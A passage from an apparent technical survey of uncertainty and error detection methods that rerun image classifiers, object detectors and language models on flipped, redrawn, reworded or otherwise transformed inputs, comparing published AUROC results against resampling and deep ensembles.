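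Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog, 5% a wolf and 5% a fox. If the flipped copy gets 85%, 10% and 5%, the divergence is 0.017. If it gets 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is 0.39. The top label is "dog" each time, so comparing only the labels would not detect the change in either case.

Bahat and colleagues also trained a small neural network to detect errors using several transformations together. They used a flip, gamma correction (which changes brightness), a change in contrast, conversion to greyscale and a slight horizontal blur. The classifier therefore runs six times per image, including once on the original. The method sorts the original's logits from highest to lowest and puts the logits of the five copies in the same class order. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, it keeps the first 20 logits from each version. The network receives these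 120 numbers and estimates the probability that the original classification is wrong. Sorting removes the information about which class each logit belongs to, so the network must learn from the pattern of the scores.

This detector needs labelled examples of the classifier's errors, preferably on images outside the classifier's training set. The plain divergence needs labels only to set the threshold.

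The baseline is again the classifier's own top probability. Bahat and colleagues tested all three scores on natural errors, meaning those that no attacker caused. They used photographs from ImageNet (1,000 classes) and smaller pictures from CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and STL-10 (10 classes). The forerunner of their paper, *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018), adds a useful control: a learned detector that sees only the original image's logits. The table gives the AUROC of each score:

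| Classifier | Own top probability | Divergence after a flip | Learned detector, original only | Learned detector, original and five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.846 | 0.869 |
| STL-10 | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adversarial training | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.868 |

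The plain comparison improves error detection very little beyond what the model's own confidence achieves. On ImageNet, it doubles the number of runs and raises AUROC by 0.010, so it correctly ranks about ten more of every 1,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. On CIFAR-100, the gain is 0.001. For the two classifiers whose training included images altered to fool them (adversarial training), the divergence detects errors less well than the top probability. Neither paper gives confidence intervals, so the smallest of these differences may be noise.

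The learned detector does better, but part of its gain doesn't come from the transformations. On ImageNet it gains 0.033 over the top probability, of which 0.024 comes from training on the original image's logits and only 0.009 from the five transformed copies. On CIFAR-100 the logits contribute 0.014 and the copies 0.016. On STL-10 the copies provide most of the gain, 0.032 out of 0.040, as they do for both adversarially trained classifiers.

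The two scores overlap, probably because an image near the boundary between two classes has both a low top probability and an output that changes easily. Rerunning the model on transformed copies should help more with confident errors, which can't be detected from the top probability. Bahat and Shakhnarovich show a misclassified photograph with a top probability close to 1 whose outputs varied considerably across the transformed copies. They don't report how common such cases are, and AUROC over all errors doesn't measure this.

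The forerunner also compares individual transformations on STL-10. When divergence alone was used to detect errors, the flip had an AUROC of 0.809, blur and contrast about 0.80, gamma correction 0.787 and greyscale only 0.708, probably because removing colour disturbs many correct classifications. But when a learned detector received the original and one transformed copy, greyscale reached 0.822, close to the flip's 0.834. A transformation that is too disruptive to work well with a simple threshold can therefore still be useful to a detector that has learned how much disturbance is normal. Adding the flip raised the learned detector's AUROC by 0.021, while adding the other four copies raised it by only another 0.012.

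### Matching boxes in object detection

An object detector returns a list of labelled boxes, so comparing its predictions requires matching the boxes in the copy to those in the original. The first step is to reverse the transformation on the copy's boxes. If an image is 1,000 pixels wide and the detector finds a pedestrian between pixels 200 and 300 of the flipped copy, the box belongs between pixels 700 and 800 of the original.

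The next step is to pair boxes that overlap enough, usually measured by *intersection over union*, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule pairs boxes with the same label and an overlap of at least 0.5. An unmatched box raises an alarm, which could mean that one run missed an object or that the other detected one that isn't there. If both runs miss the same pedestrian, the comparison raises no alarm because there is no box to compare.

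Comparing boxes by their overlap is unreliable for small objects. If a box moves sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap is 0.82 when the box is 100 pixels wide but only 0.33 when it is 20 pixels wide, so the check reports a disagreement for the small box even though both runs found the object. Rotation also reduces the overlap, because an upright box in the rotated copy becomes tilted in the original, and the new upright box drawn around it is larger. After a shift or a crop, the user also has to ignore objects that have left the frame.

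These steps make the comparison possible, but the model may still make the same errors on the transformed image. Nagao and Machida's detector repeated most of its errors when the camera moved slightly to the side. That was a real change of viewpoint, so it does not show how well a flip would work.

### Redrawn charts and vision-language models

It is often unclear whether altering a photograph has changed the correct answer. Charts avoid this problem because a program can redraw the same data in another style. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) generated 1,050 charts with questions, drew each chart in eight styles, and gave them to three vision-language models from 2024 and early 2025. They used the level of agreement among each model's eight answers as the warning score. For numerical questions, they counted answers within 5% of the median as agreeing.

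They compared this score with the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, agreement had an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.771 for average probability. On InternVL2-8B, the figures were 0.907 and 0.875, and on Qwen2.5-VL-3B the two were statistically tied at 0.858 and 0.867. The gains on the first two models are larger than the 0.010 gain from a flip on ImageNet, but they took eight runs instead of two.

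Khanbayov and Kurban also compared asking a model once about each of eight drawings with asking it eight times about the same drawing. Redrawing gave a higher AUROC on all three models, by an average of 0.102, so the benefit came from changing the image and not just from asking eight times.

Most of that benefit seems to depend on switching between two plotting libraries, the software that draws the chart. This switch raised the rate of differing answers by 10 percentage points. Adding or removing bar labels raised it by 4 points and changing the bars' orientation by 2, while no other style change had an effect distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the experiment also suggests this, because a software fault caused every chart to be drawn with the same library, and agreement then did worse than word probabilities on all three models.

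The models got between 36% and 44% of single drawings wrong, so the results may not carry over to current models that make fewer errors. All the charts were synthetic. The method also needs the data behind the chart, which a user with only a picture doesn't have.

A user who has the data behind a chart can also edit the data so that the correct answer changes by a known amount. Doubling every value in a series, for example, should double any reading from it. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, tested such edits on 900 charts with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their results table gives an AUROC of 0.788 for redrawing, 0.881 for the edits and 0.906 for both together. The edits took at most four runs per chart, and redrawing took nine. According to the paper's text, however, redrawing has a higher AUROC than the edits, which contradicts the table. The text matches the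 table's figures for redrawing and for the combination, so the 0.881 is the least certain of the three.

Medical images can be altered much less freely than charts, and in one test mild changes made almost no difference. In *UniVRSE*, Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, 200 open-ended questions about radiology images. Their baseline was *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Its AUROC was 0.7187 with answers from the original image and 0.7194 with answers from slightly cropped, rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened copies. Changes mild enough to be safe in a scan may be too small to leave the failure region.

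Liao and colleagues got a larger gain from a method that partly reverses the usual reasoning. They added enough noise to each image to hide fine details, then compared the model's answers with those for the clean image. If an answer is just as likely without those details, the model may have guessed it from the question instead of reading it from the image. The score is the entropy of softmax(2P − P′), where P and P′ are the probabilities of the groups of answers for the clean and noisy images.

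Suppose that 90% of the answers to the clean image mean one thing and 10% another. If the noisy image gives the same split, the score is 0.62. If it gives an even split, the score falls to 0.45, so the answer that depended on the image looks less suspect. But if every answer to both images means the same thing, there is only one group and the score is zero, so a mistake that the model repeats every time still goes undetected.

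This contrast raised AUROC to 0.744, and adding the mild transformations raised it to 0.763. The third of four noise levels worked best. The contrast needs a second set of answers, so it used more answers than the baseline.

In *HEDGE*, Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) tested the same contrast score with three models on 451 radiology questions and 500 questions about endoscopy images. The score used ten answers from the clean image and ten from distorted copies, twice as many as the baseline, which was the semantic entropy of the ten clean answers alone. The results were mixed. In the best case overall, the contrast had an AUROC of 0.891 against 0.876 for the baseline, but Gautam and colleagues regard differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible noise. The contrast scored 0.762 against 0.700 in one setting with Med-Gemma, and 0.725 against 0.753 in one with LLaVA-Med.

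Distortion looked more useful when very few answers were sampled. With one clean answer and one distorted answer, the score in effect depends only on whether the two match, which is the simplest form of the transformed rerun. On the radiology questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, depending on the prompt and how answers were grouped. Comparing the model's baseline answer with a new answer about the clean image gave 0.55 to 0.68. Semantic entropy was at chance, because a single answer has no spread.

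### Training on the same transformations

Developers often train classifiers on flipped, cropped or recoloured copies of their images, a practice called *data augmentation*. This could undermine the check, because a classifier that has learned to treat an image and its mirror image alike might give both the same wrong label.

Bahat and colleagues argue that augmentation does not necessarily have this effect. It trains the classifier to label each copy correctly but does not directly reward it for giving two copies of the same image the same output, so its outputs can still differ on an unfamiliar image that it gets wrong. The ImageNet classifier in their study had trained on flipped images, and the flip still separated right from wrong answers to some extent. They also compared a classifier trained with flips to one trained without them on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes,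 and found "no meaningful difference" in how well the check rejected errors. But they give no figures for this comparison, and it covers only one transformation and one easy dataset, so it is weak support for their conclusion that augmentation doesn't matter.

Training that does reward agreement can make agreement a less reliable sign of correctness. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban took the most common of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's eight answers to each chart, right or wrong, and trained the model to give that answer. They did five training runs with 250 charts each. On the chart types used in training, the AUROC of agreement fell in every run, by 0.014 to 0.124, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 4 to 21 percentage points. Where the majority answer was wrong, the training taught the model to repeat the mistake more consistently.

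On two chart types absent from the training, accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points, but the AUROC of agreement rose slightly in every run. The loss of signal was therefore limited to the kinds of chart the model had trained on. Unlike this experiment, ordinary augmentation uses correct labels, so it penalises shared mistakes instead of reinforcing them. The risk is greater when a developer has no labels and trains a model on its own answers to transformed images. Anyone who then uses the same transformations as a check needs to measure the repeat rate again, because the training may have raised it.

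## Rewording questions and comparing the answers

The simplest way to transform a language model's input is to reword the question. The user writes several rewordings, discards any that change the meaning, and asks the model each of the others in a separate conversation. The user then decides which answers mean the same thing and scores the amount of disagreement. Rewording the question and comparing the answers are both harder than the equivalent steps for image classifiers. A program can mirror a photograph exactly, but no program can guarantee that a reworded question still has the same answer. Comparing answers takes more than checking whether two class labels match, because two sentences can give the same answer in different words, or different answers in nearly the same words.

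### One question and five rewordings

Suppose a user asks a small language model who was the first person to fly solo and non-stop across the Atlantic. The correct answer is Charles Lindbergh, in 1927. The model instead names John Alcock and Arthur Brown, who made the first non-stop crossing in 1919 but flew together. The user then tries five rewordings (the answers are invented):

| Rewording | Answer |
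|---|---|
| Who was the first to fly across the Atlantic alone and without stopping? | Charles Lindbergh |
| Which pilot made the first solo non-stop flight across the Atlantic? | Lindbergh, in 1927 |
| Who first crossed the Atlantic by plane on their own, without landing on the way? | Alcock and Brown |
| What is the name of the first solo pilot to cross the Atlantic non-stop? | John Alcock and Arthur Brown |
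| Who was the first person to fly non-stop across the Atlantic? | Alcock and Brown |

The fifth rewording leaves out "solo", which makes it a different question, so the user should discard it. Two of the other four answers match the original answer, which gives an agreement score of 0.5. If the user treats anything below 0.7 as suspect, the check catches the error. Keeping the fifth rewording would raise the score to 0.6, because the correct answer to that different question happens to match the model's wrong answer to the original.

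The faulty rewording can also cause a false alarm for a user who treats any disagreement as a warning. If the model had correctly named Lindbergh in reply to the original question and the first four rewordings, the fifth would still produce Alcock and Brown.

The check can also fail when the tested model writes the rewordings. If the model's mistake comes from ignoring the word "solo", it may leave that word out of all five versions. Every answer is then Alcock and Brown, the agreement score is 1, and the user misses the error. Asking the same model to check that the rewordings keep the original meaning may not help, because if it ignores "solo" again, it would treat the questions with and without the word as equivalent.

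### Who writes the rewordings, and how many

Having the tested model reword the questions is convenient because it requires no other software. Yang, Chen and Pitas (*Just rephrase it!*, 2024) gave a second copy of the tested model one example and one of four instructions: replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, rewrite the question more freely, or expand it with extra context. They hid the multiple-choice options from this copy so that they could not influence its wording.

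Even so, some rewordings drifted from the original meaning. One question asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option was saliva in the mouth. The expanded version asked about changes "through enzyme secretion", which points towards two wrong options, enzymes in the stomach and enzymes in the small intestine. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the model Mistral-7B answered 74% of the original questions correctly. The most common answer across ten rewordings was correct only 53% to 62% of the time, depending on the instruction. A user who keeps the original answer avoids this loss, but a bad rewording that changes a correct answer can still cause a false alarm.

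Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, had ChatGPT write all the rewordings in a single request, whichever model they were testing. They did not discard poor rewordings but gave them less weight. If wᵢ is the similarity between rewording i and the original question, and sᵢ is the similarity between their answers, then

confidence = (sum of wᵢ × sᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

This weighting protects against rewordings that look very different from the original, but not against small changes that alter the meaning. In the flight example, the faulty rewording differs from the original by little more than one word, so it might get the highest weight. With weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95, the confidence is 0.59, almost the same as the unweighted 0.6.

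Changing the input by fixed rules avoids having to write paraphrases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tried adding line breaks or extra question marks, and changing the system prompt, which tells the model what kind of assistant it is. These changes are very unlikely to alter the meaning, but they also leave the wording of the question the same. Paraphrasing gave better-calibrated confidence in more than half of their tests.

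*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a more aggressive set of rules. Its program replaces a keyword with a synonym, a more general term or a more specific one, or deletes it. It then cuts the resulting sentences into pieces, recombines the pieces and makes further alterations, stopping once all the versions have drifted too far from the original. Many of these versions must change the question somewhat, but they gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three datasets compared, with both models tested. This resembles Ammann and Knight's finding that the size of a displacement can matter more than the number of retries.

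About five rewordings are usually enough. Gao, Zhang and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy stopped improving at about that number. Yang, Chen and Pitas found that AUROC kept rising with more rewordings, but the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between confidence and outcome, was best at about five.

### Deciding whether two answers agree

Rewording checks take most of their scoring methods from resampling. The simplest, *self-consistency*, collects several reasoned answers to one question and returns the most common one. The share of answers that match it can serve as a confidence score. Exact matching works well for numbers, option letters and yes-or-no answers, but in the flight example it would treat "Charles Lindbergh" and "Lindbergh, in 1927" as a disagreement.

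*SelfCheckGPT* can compare answers with an *entailment model*, a language model trained to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each sentence of the original answer, the model estimates how strongly each resampled answer contradicts that sentence, and *SelfCheckGPT* averages the estimates. The year in "Lindbergh, in 1927" doesn't raise the average, because it doesn't contradict anything in the shorter answer.

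Semantic entropy, the earlier baseline for medical images, also uses an entailment model, but it sorts the answers into groups. Two answers are in the same group only if each implies the other. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is the sum over all groups of −p × ln(p). Five answers that all mean the same thing score 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.50 and a 3–2 split scores 0.67.

This grouping loses information. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the score has only seven possible values and many questions tie. The score also doesn't depend on which answer the user received, so a 4–1 split gives 0.50 whether that answer is in the group of four or is the odd one out. A strict entailment model might also separate answers that differ only in detail, such as "Lindbergh" and "Lindbergh, in 1927", because the second implies the first but not the reverse.

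Comparing *embeddings* is an alternative that takes less computation. A program converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Answers on the same subject can have similar vectors even when they disagree. "Alcock and Brown made the first such flight, in 1919" and "Charles Lindbergh made the first such flight, in 1927" share most of their words and all of their subject matter, so a lenient threshold would count them as agreeing.

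A user can also ask a language model whether two answers mean the same thing. The model can use the question as context, which helps with short answers, but each comparison requires another run, and the model makes mistakes of its own. If the user tells it to ignore minor differences, it may treat a wrong date as minor.

The choice of scoring method has a measurable effect. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested scoring methods on four models and three sets of open-ended questions, with five resampled answers per question. SelfCheckGPT and three other scores based on entailment had an average AUROC of about 0.78, while two scores based on embeddings had 0.765 and 0.771. Wang and Zhang suggest that embeddings miss conflicts over names, dates and quantities. But semantic entropy, which also uses entailment,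 had only 0.761, so using an entailment model does not guarantee a high AUROC.

### What rewording adds to resampling

Resampling usually repeats a wrong answer if that answer is highly probable. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) concludes that consistency checks struggle with subtle factual errors and depend heavily on the diversity of the prompts. Rewording changes the input, so the new question may fall outside the set of inputs that the model gets wrong.

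Gao, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger. The model answered "No", which is wrong, with a probability of 92%, so resampling would have repeated the error about nine times in ten. When the question was reworded in four ways, the model answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, with probabilities from 83% to 97%, so its answer depended on the phrasing even though it was confident each time.

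The example does not show how often this happens, and neither do the overall results in *SPUQ*. Gao, Zhang and colleagues reduced *calibration error*, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by about half on average. But a score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC at 0.5. The improvement also didn't come from rewording alone. Their method could raise the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and this by itself tended to reduce calibration error.

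Yang, Chen and Pitas do report AUROC. Their larger gains are over a baseline that gives every answer 100% confidence, which has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition and amounts to no check at all. A more useful comparison is with resampling, which they ran on ARC-Challenge, the easier ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The averages over the three sets are:

| Model | Resampling only | Synonyms | New structure | Free paraphrase | Expansion |
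|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Rewording improved the check greatly for Mistral-7B and somewhat for Llama-2-7B, but made it worse for Llama-2-13B, the largest of the three. The gains are hard to interpret because the AUROC in the rewording columns is calculated for the most common answer across the rewordings, not the answer to the original question. Poor rewordings make that most common answer wrong more often, but they also tend to scatter the answers, which makes these errors easy to detect. AUROC can therefore rise even if the check catches no more of the errors in the original answers. The Brier score, which also penalises lost accuracy, improved in only 6 of the 36 combinations of model, dataset and instruction.

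The paper's theory also suggests a limit to what rewording can reveal. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model always gives the one with the higher internal score. Let d be the lead of the higher score. Each rewording shifts this lead by a random amount. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with a scale of 1, then

share of rewordings that keep the original answer = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

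This is exactly the probability that the model assigns to its answer. With a lead of 2, for example, both figures are 88%. Rewording would then recover a confidence figure that the model's provider hides, but it would add nothing for a user who can already see it. If the model assigned 99% to a wrong answer, it would repeat that answer in 99% of rewordings. The Jay-Z example doesn't fit this account, since the answer changed in half of the rewordings despite a probability of 92%. In the nine comparisons that Yang, Chen and Pitas made, rewording also had a higher AUROC than the model's own answer probabilities, although it lowered accuracy in eight of them.

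Song and colleagues used a more elaborate score and report gains over resampling. They put each question and nine paraphrases to GPT-3.5 several times, then measured whether similar questions led to similar answers. AUROC ranged from 0.695 to 0.788 on five datasets, ahead of every resampling method they tested. The lead was large on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where their score reached 0.780 and the next best method reached 0.648. On the other four datasets the lead was between 0.014 and 0.054, and the published margins of error were mostly around 0.05.

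Much of this advantage seems to come from the extra answers. When Song and colleagues used only one answer per question, the best resampling method beat rewording on four of the five datasets, though sometimes by very little. One of their baselines, kernel language entropy, may have been faulty. Its AUROC was between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset, well below chance, and reversing its scores would have given 0.64 to 0.67. In Wang and Zhang's tests, kernel language entropy reached 0.781, while Song and colleagues' own score came last among 11 methods, at 0.756.

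Wang and Zhang's benchmark comes closest to a matched budget. The resampling methods compared five answers to the original question, while the rewording methods used the original and four rewordings. The models were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each dataset. The rewording score came from *SPUQ* and used embeddings, so it is best to compare it with a resampling score that also used embeddings. The last column shows SelfCheckGPT:

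| Dataset | Rewording, embeddings | Resampling, embeddings | Resampling, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.803 | 0.766 | 0.782 |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.796 | 0.773 | 0.803 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.728 | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Average | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.783 |

When both checks use embeddings, rewording does better on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but worse on CoQA, possibly because rewording can easily spoil a question that depends on what came before it, such as "Where did she go next?" The average gain is about 0.01, similar to the gain from flipping ImageNet photographs. Keeping the original question and switching from embeddings to entailment gains slightly more. The benchmark does not include rewording with SelfCheckGPT's entailment score, which might do better than either change alone.

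These differences are small enough to be partly noise. For example, GPT-5-mini gets about 5% of the CoQA questions wrong, so its AUROC there depends on about 25 errors. The two embedding scores also differ slightly in design, because the rewording score compares each answer with the original one, while the resampling score averages over all pairs of answers.

Rewording also takes more computation than resampling for the same number of runs, because writing the rewordings takes at least one extra run. Resampling is also easier to speed up. In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) say that resampling usually takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer, but that resampled answers often begin with the same words. They made resampling up to three times faster, without reducing AUROC, by storing and reusing the calculations for those shared openings. Reworded questions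 cannot share these calculations, which are valid only if all the preceding text, including the question, is identical.

Resampling can be a weak baseline on very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and found an AUROC of only 0.638 for self-consistency with five answers. Semantic entropy gave correct answers higher warning scores than wrong ones. Having the model evaluate its own answer worked better than either method, with an AUROC of 0.688.

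### Shuffling, translating and reordering

Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question also preserves the correct answer. The user can then compare the text of the chosen options instead of their letters, which exposes a model that tends to choose the first option whatever it contains. A second test, which Wang and Zhang call UF Calibration, replaces the text of the option the model chose with "all other options are wrong". If the model's choice was stable, it should choose the replacement, which amounts to the same answer.

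Translating the question changes every word, so it alters the input more than most paraphrases do. But the translation may lose a distinction that the answer depends on, and a model that performs worse in the second language will cause false alarms. The user also has to compare answers across languages. Reordering is safer when a problem lists independent facts, as many logic puzzles do, but it's unsuitable for a story or a recipe, where the order is part of the information.

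### Questions whose answers must change

All these checks test whether an answer stays the same when it should, so they can't expose a model that gives the same answer, such as "No", to every question. A transformation that should change the answer avoids this problem. If the user swaps the names in the question about Jay-Z and Kendrick Lamar, a "No" must become a "Yes". If a recipe for four people needs 300 grams of flour, the same recipe for eight needs 600. Software testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*, meaning a known relation between the outputs for related inputs.

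Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, applied the idea to answers instead of questions. Their method, MetaQA, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question in a short sentence.
2. The model writes several restatements of that sentence and several negations of it.
3. In separate queries, the model judges whether each new sentence is true, answering "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
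4. A restatement that the model rejects scores 1, and so does a negation that it accepts. The opposite verdicts score 0, and "Not sure" scores 0.5. The average is the warning score.

If the model accepts every sentence, the restatements score 0 and the negations score 1. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5, high enough to raise an alarm at the threshold Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues used. A check with restatements alone would have given this model a 0, the best possible score.

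One example is the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains. The model repeated the myth when asked what percentage people use, and again when resampled, so SelfCheckGPT gave a warning score of only 0.2. But judging a statement is a different task from producing an answer, and the model rejected restatements of the myth when asked whether they were true, so MetaQA gave a score of 0.75.

MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT across 1,582 questions from three datasets. With GPT-4o, it caught an average of 50% of the false answers, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT. About 70% of the answers it flagged were actually false, compared with 63% for SelfCheckGPT. It used about 1,590 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, while SelfCheckGPT used about 1,890 and a plain answer used about 100.

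The resampling baseline may have been at a disadvantage, however. The paper gives a temperature of 0.1 for all the models in one place but reports elsewhere that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5. Wang and Zhang used 1.0. A low temperature makes resampled answers more alike, so SelfCheckGPT has less disagreement to detect.

Negations can also fail to contradict the original answer. For the brain myth, one supposed negation was that people typically leave 90% of their brains unused, which restates the myth. The model correctly rejected it, but the scoring rule counted the rejection as evidence that the original answer was true. If the original answer were correct, the same mistake would make a false alarm more likely.

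The user can also check probabilities, because the chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%. This check is particularly useful for forecasts, because the user can do it before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. The total is 120%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more. The check does not show which one, and two figures that add up to 100% may both be badly wrong.

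DiNCo, one of the methods in Wang and Zhang's benchmark, asks the model for several possible answers and its confidence in each. If the confidences in mutually exclusive answers add up to more than 1, DiNCo divides each one by the total. Suppose a model is asked who first flew nonstop across the Atlantic, and it reports 0.9 for Alcock and Brown and 0.8 for Lindbergh. Its corrected confidence in Alcock and Brown is 0.9 / 1.7, or 0.53. DiNCo then averages this figure with the agreement among resampled answers. Wang and Zhang found it one of the strongest methods for open-ended questions.

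A simpler method asks the model, in a single run, to list possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. In the same benchmark, this method had an average AUROC of 0.771, almost as high as the 0.776 for the original question and four rewordings. Running it five times and averaging the probabilities of answers with the same meaning raised the AUROC to 0.825. The final answers sometimes differed from those the rewording check assessed, but their average accuracy was similar, at 70.5% against 69.6%. On this evidence, a user who can run the model five times would do better to ask for these probabilities each time than to reword the question.

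## Transformed images against independently trained networks

Several researchers have tested altered images and separately trained networks on the same task. Most of the image classifiers they used are years old, so the error rates are out of date. The gap between the two checks is still informative, and a 2026 test of object detectors found a similar gap.

### The deep ensemble equivalent

A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks with the same design but different random starting weights in training, whose probabilities the user averages. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, used such ensembles as a unit of measurement. The *deep ensemble equivalent* of a method is the number of separately trained networks that would do equally well. Finding it takes three steps:

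1. Run the method k times on each test image and average the class probabilities. Rescale them with a single constant, tuned on other images, so that a method doesn't lose points just for being too confident or too cautious overall.
2. Take the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and average it over all the images. A probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 and a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69.
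3. Find the smallest deep ensemble that scores at least as well, interpolating between whole numbers of networks.

The paper gives no equivalent for a single network run on altered copies, but its other figures are enough to work one out. On ImageNet, Ashukha and colleagues ran ResNet-50, a 2015 classifier design, on random crops and flips of each image. The table reverses the sign of the score, so lower is better. A single network scored 0.938 on the original images.

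| Runs per image | One network, altered copies | Separate networks, original image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.823 |
| 10 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| 50 | 0.805 | 0.788 |

Fifty altered copies therefore match ten independently trained networks. Most other low-compute methods achieved far less. Fifty snapshots of the weights, saved during one long training run, were equivalent to 4.2 networks, and adding random noise to the weights was equivalent to at most 1.2.

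With fewer runs, altered copies do much worse. Five copies give only a third of the improvement that five networks give, and ten copies give about two thirds. Assuming the usual diminishing returns from extra networks, ten copies are worth two or three networks and five are worth little more than one. Ashukha and colleagues write that a single network with altered copies performs close to a deep ensemble of the same size, but their figures support this only for large numbers of runs, and few users would run a check 50 times per image.

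Altered copies did worse on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For all four network designs tested on CIFAR-10, averaging one network's predictions over 100 altered copies of each picture produced more errors than averaging the predictions of five separate networks. On CIFAR-100, a single ResNet-164 got 21.4% of the pictures wrong. Averaging over 100 altered copies reduced this to 20.2%, while averaging five networks reduced it to 17.5%. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that small pictures don't allow much variety in crops.

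They also gave each network in the ensemble its own altered copy of the image, which requires no additional runs. On ImageNet this improved the score of ten networks from 0.805 to 0.793 and that of 50 networks from 0.788 to 0.739. It worsened the score of five networks from 0.823 to 0.855, perhaps because some random crops were extreme and five runs are too few to average them out.

The deep ensemble equivalent measures the quality of the averaged probabilities, not how many errors a disagreement would catch. If averaging raises the probability of the correct class from 0.6 to 0.9 on an image the network already classified correctly, the score improves even though there was no error to catch. The figures therefore show how much new information the extra runs add, but are only indirect evidence about error detection.

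Ashukha and colleagues also warn against comparing AUROC for error detection across different models, because each model makes different errors and the detection problem therefore changes. This warning applies if the user replaces the original answers with the ensemble's, but not if one model's answers stay fixed and only the check changes.

### PolygraphMR: different preprocessing and different weights

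*Efficient and Dependable Deep Learning Systems* (Latifi, 2023) describes PolygraphMR, a system first published in 2020 that sends differently processed versions of an image to several networks. These versions may include the original, a mirror image and a copy with altered brightness. The system accepts a label if enough networks choose it with enough confidence, and otherwise marks the answer as unreliable.

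Latifi trained each PolygraphMR network on images processed in the same way as its test images, so each network learned its own weights. PolygraphMR therefore changes both the model and the input, and its results can't show what altered inputs would achieve with a single model.

Altering the inputs caught more errors than retraining alone in Latifi's tests of six classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The tests compared PolygraphMR, which alters the inputs, with ordinary redundancy, in which the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Each system had to accept as many correct answers as the single original network gave. On average, four ordinary networks caught 29% of the original network's errors, four PolygraphMR networks caught 41%, and six PolygraphMR networks caught 48%.

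Part of that advantage could come from PolygraphMR's decision rule, so Latifi tested the rule and the preprocessing separately on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. With six networks, the rule caught an additional 4% of the errors and the preprocessing another 18.5%. Even 100 ordinary networks with the same rule caught 15% fewer of the errors than the six with preprocessing, so going from six to 100 ordinary networks added only about three percentage points. Networks of the same design trained on the same pictures seem to share many of their errors, and changing the pictures makes the networks differ more.

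Running four networks takes about four times as much energy as running one. Latifi reduced this by using less precise arithmetic and by running only some of the networks at first, adding the others if the early answers were inconclusive. Most images needed only two networks. Energy use fell to 1.86 times that of a single network, but the share of errors caught also fell, from 41% to 33.5%. The saving is smaller for difficult images, which still need all four networks, so the longest response times did not improve in the same way.

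The dissertation also includes SoftFusion, a system that does rerun one unchanged model. It gives an object detector several altered copies of an image, reverses the alterations on the resulting boxes and merges them. This improved average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, by 3.45%. It added less than 25% to the response time because the hardware processed the copies together. The accuracy gain is for the merged output, so it doesn't show how many errors would be revealed by disagreements between the results for different copies.

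### Do separate networks err on the same images?

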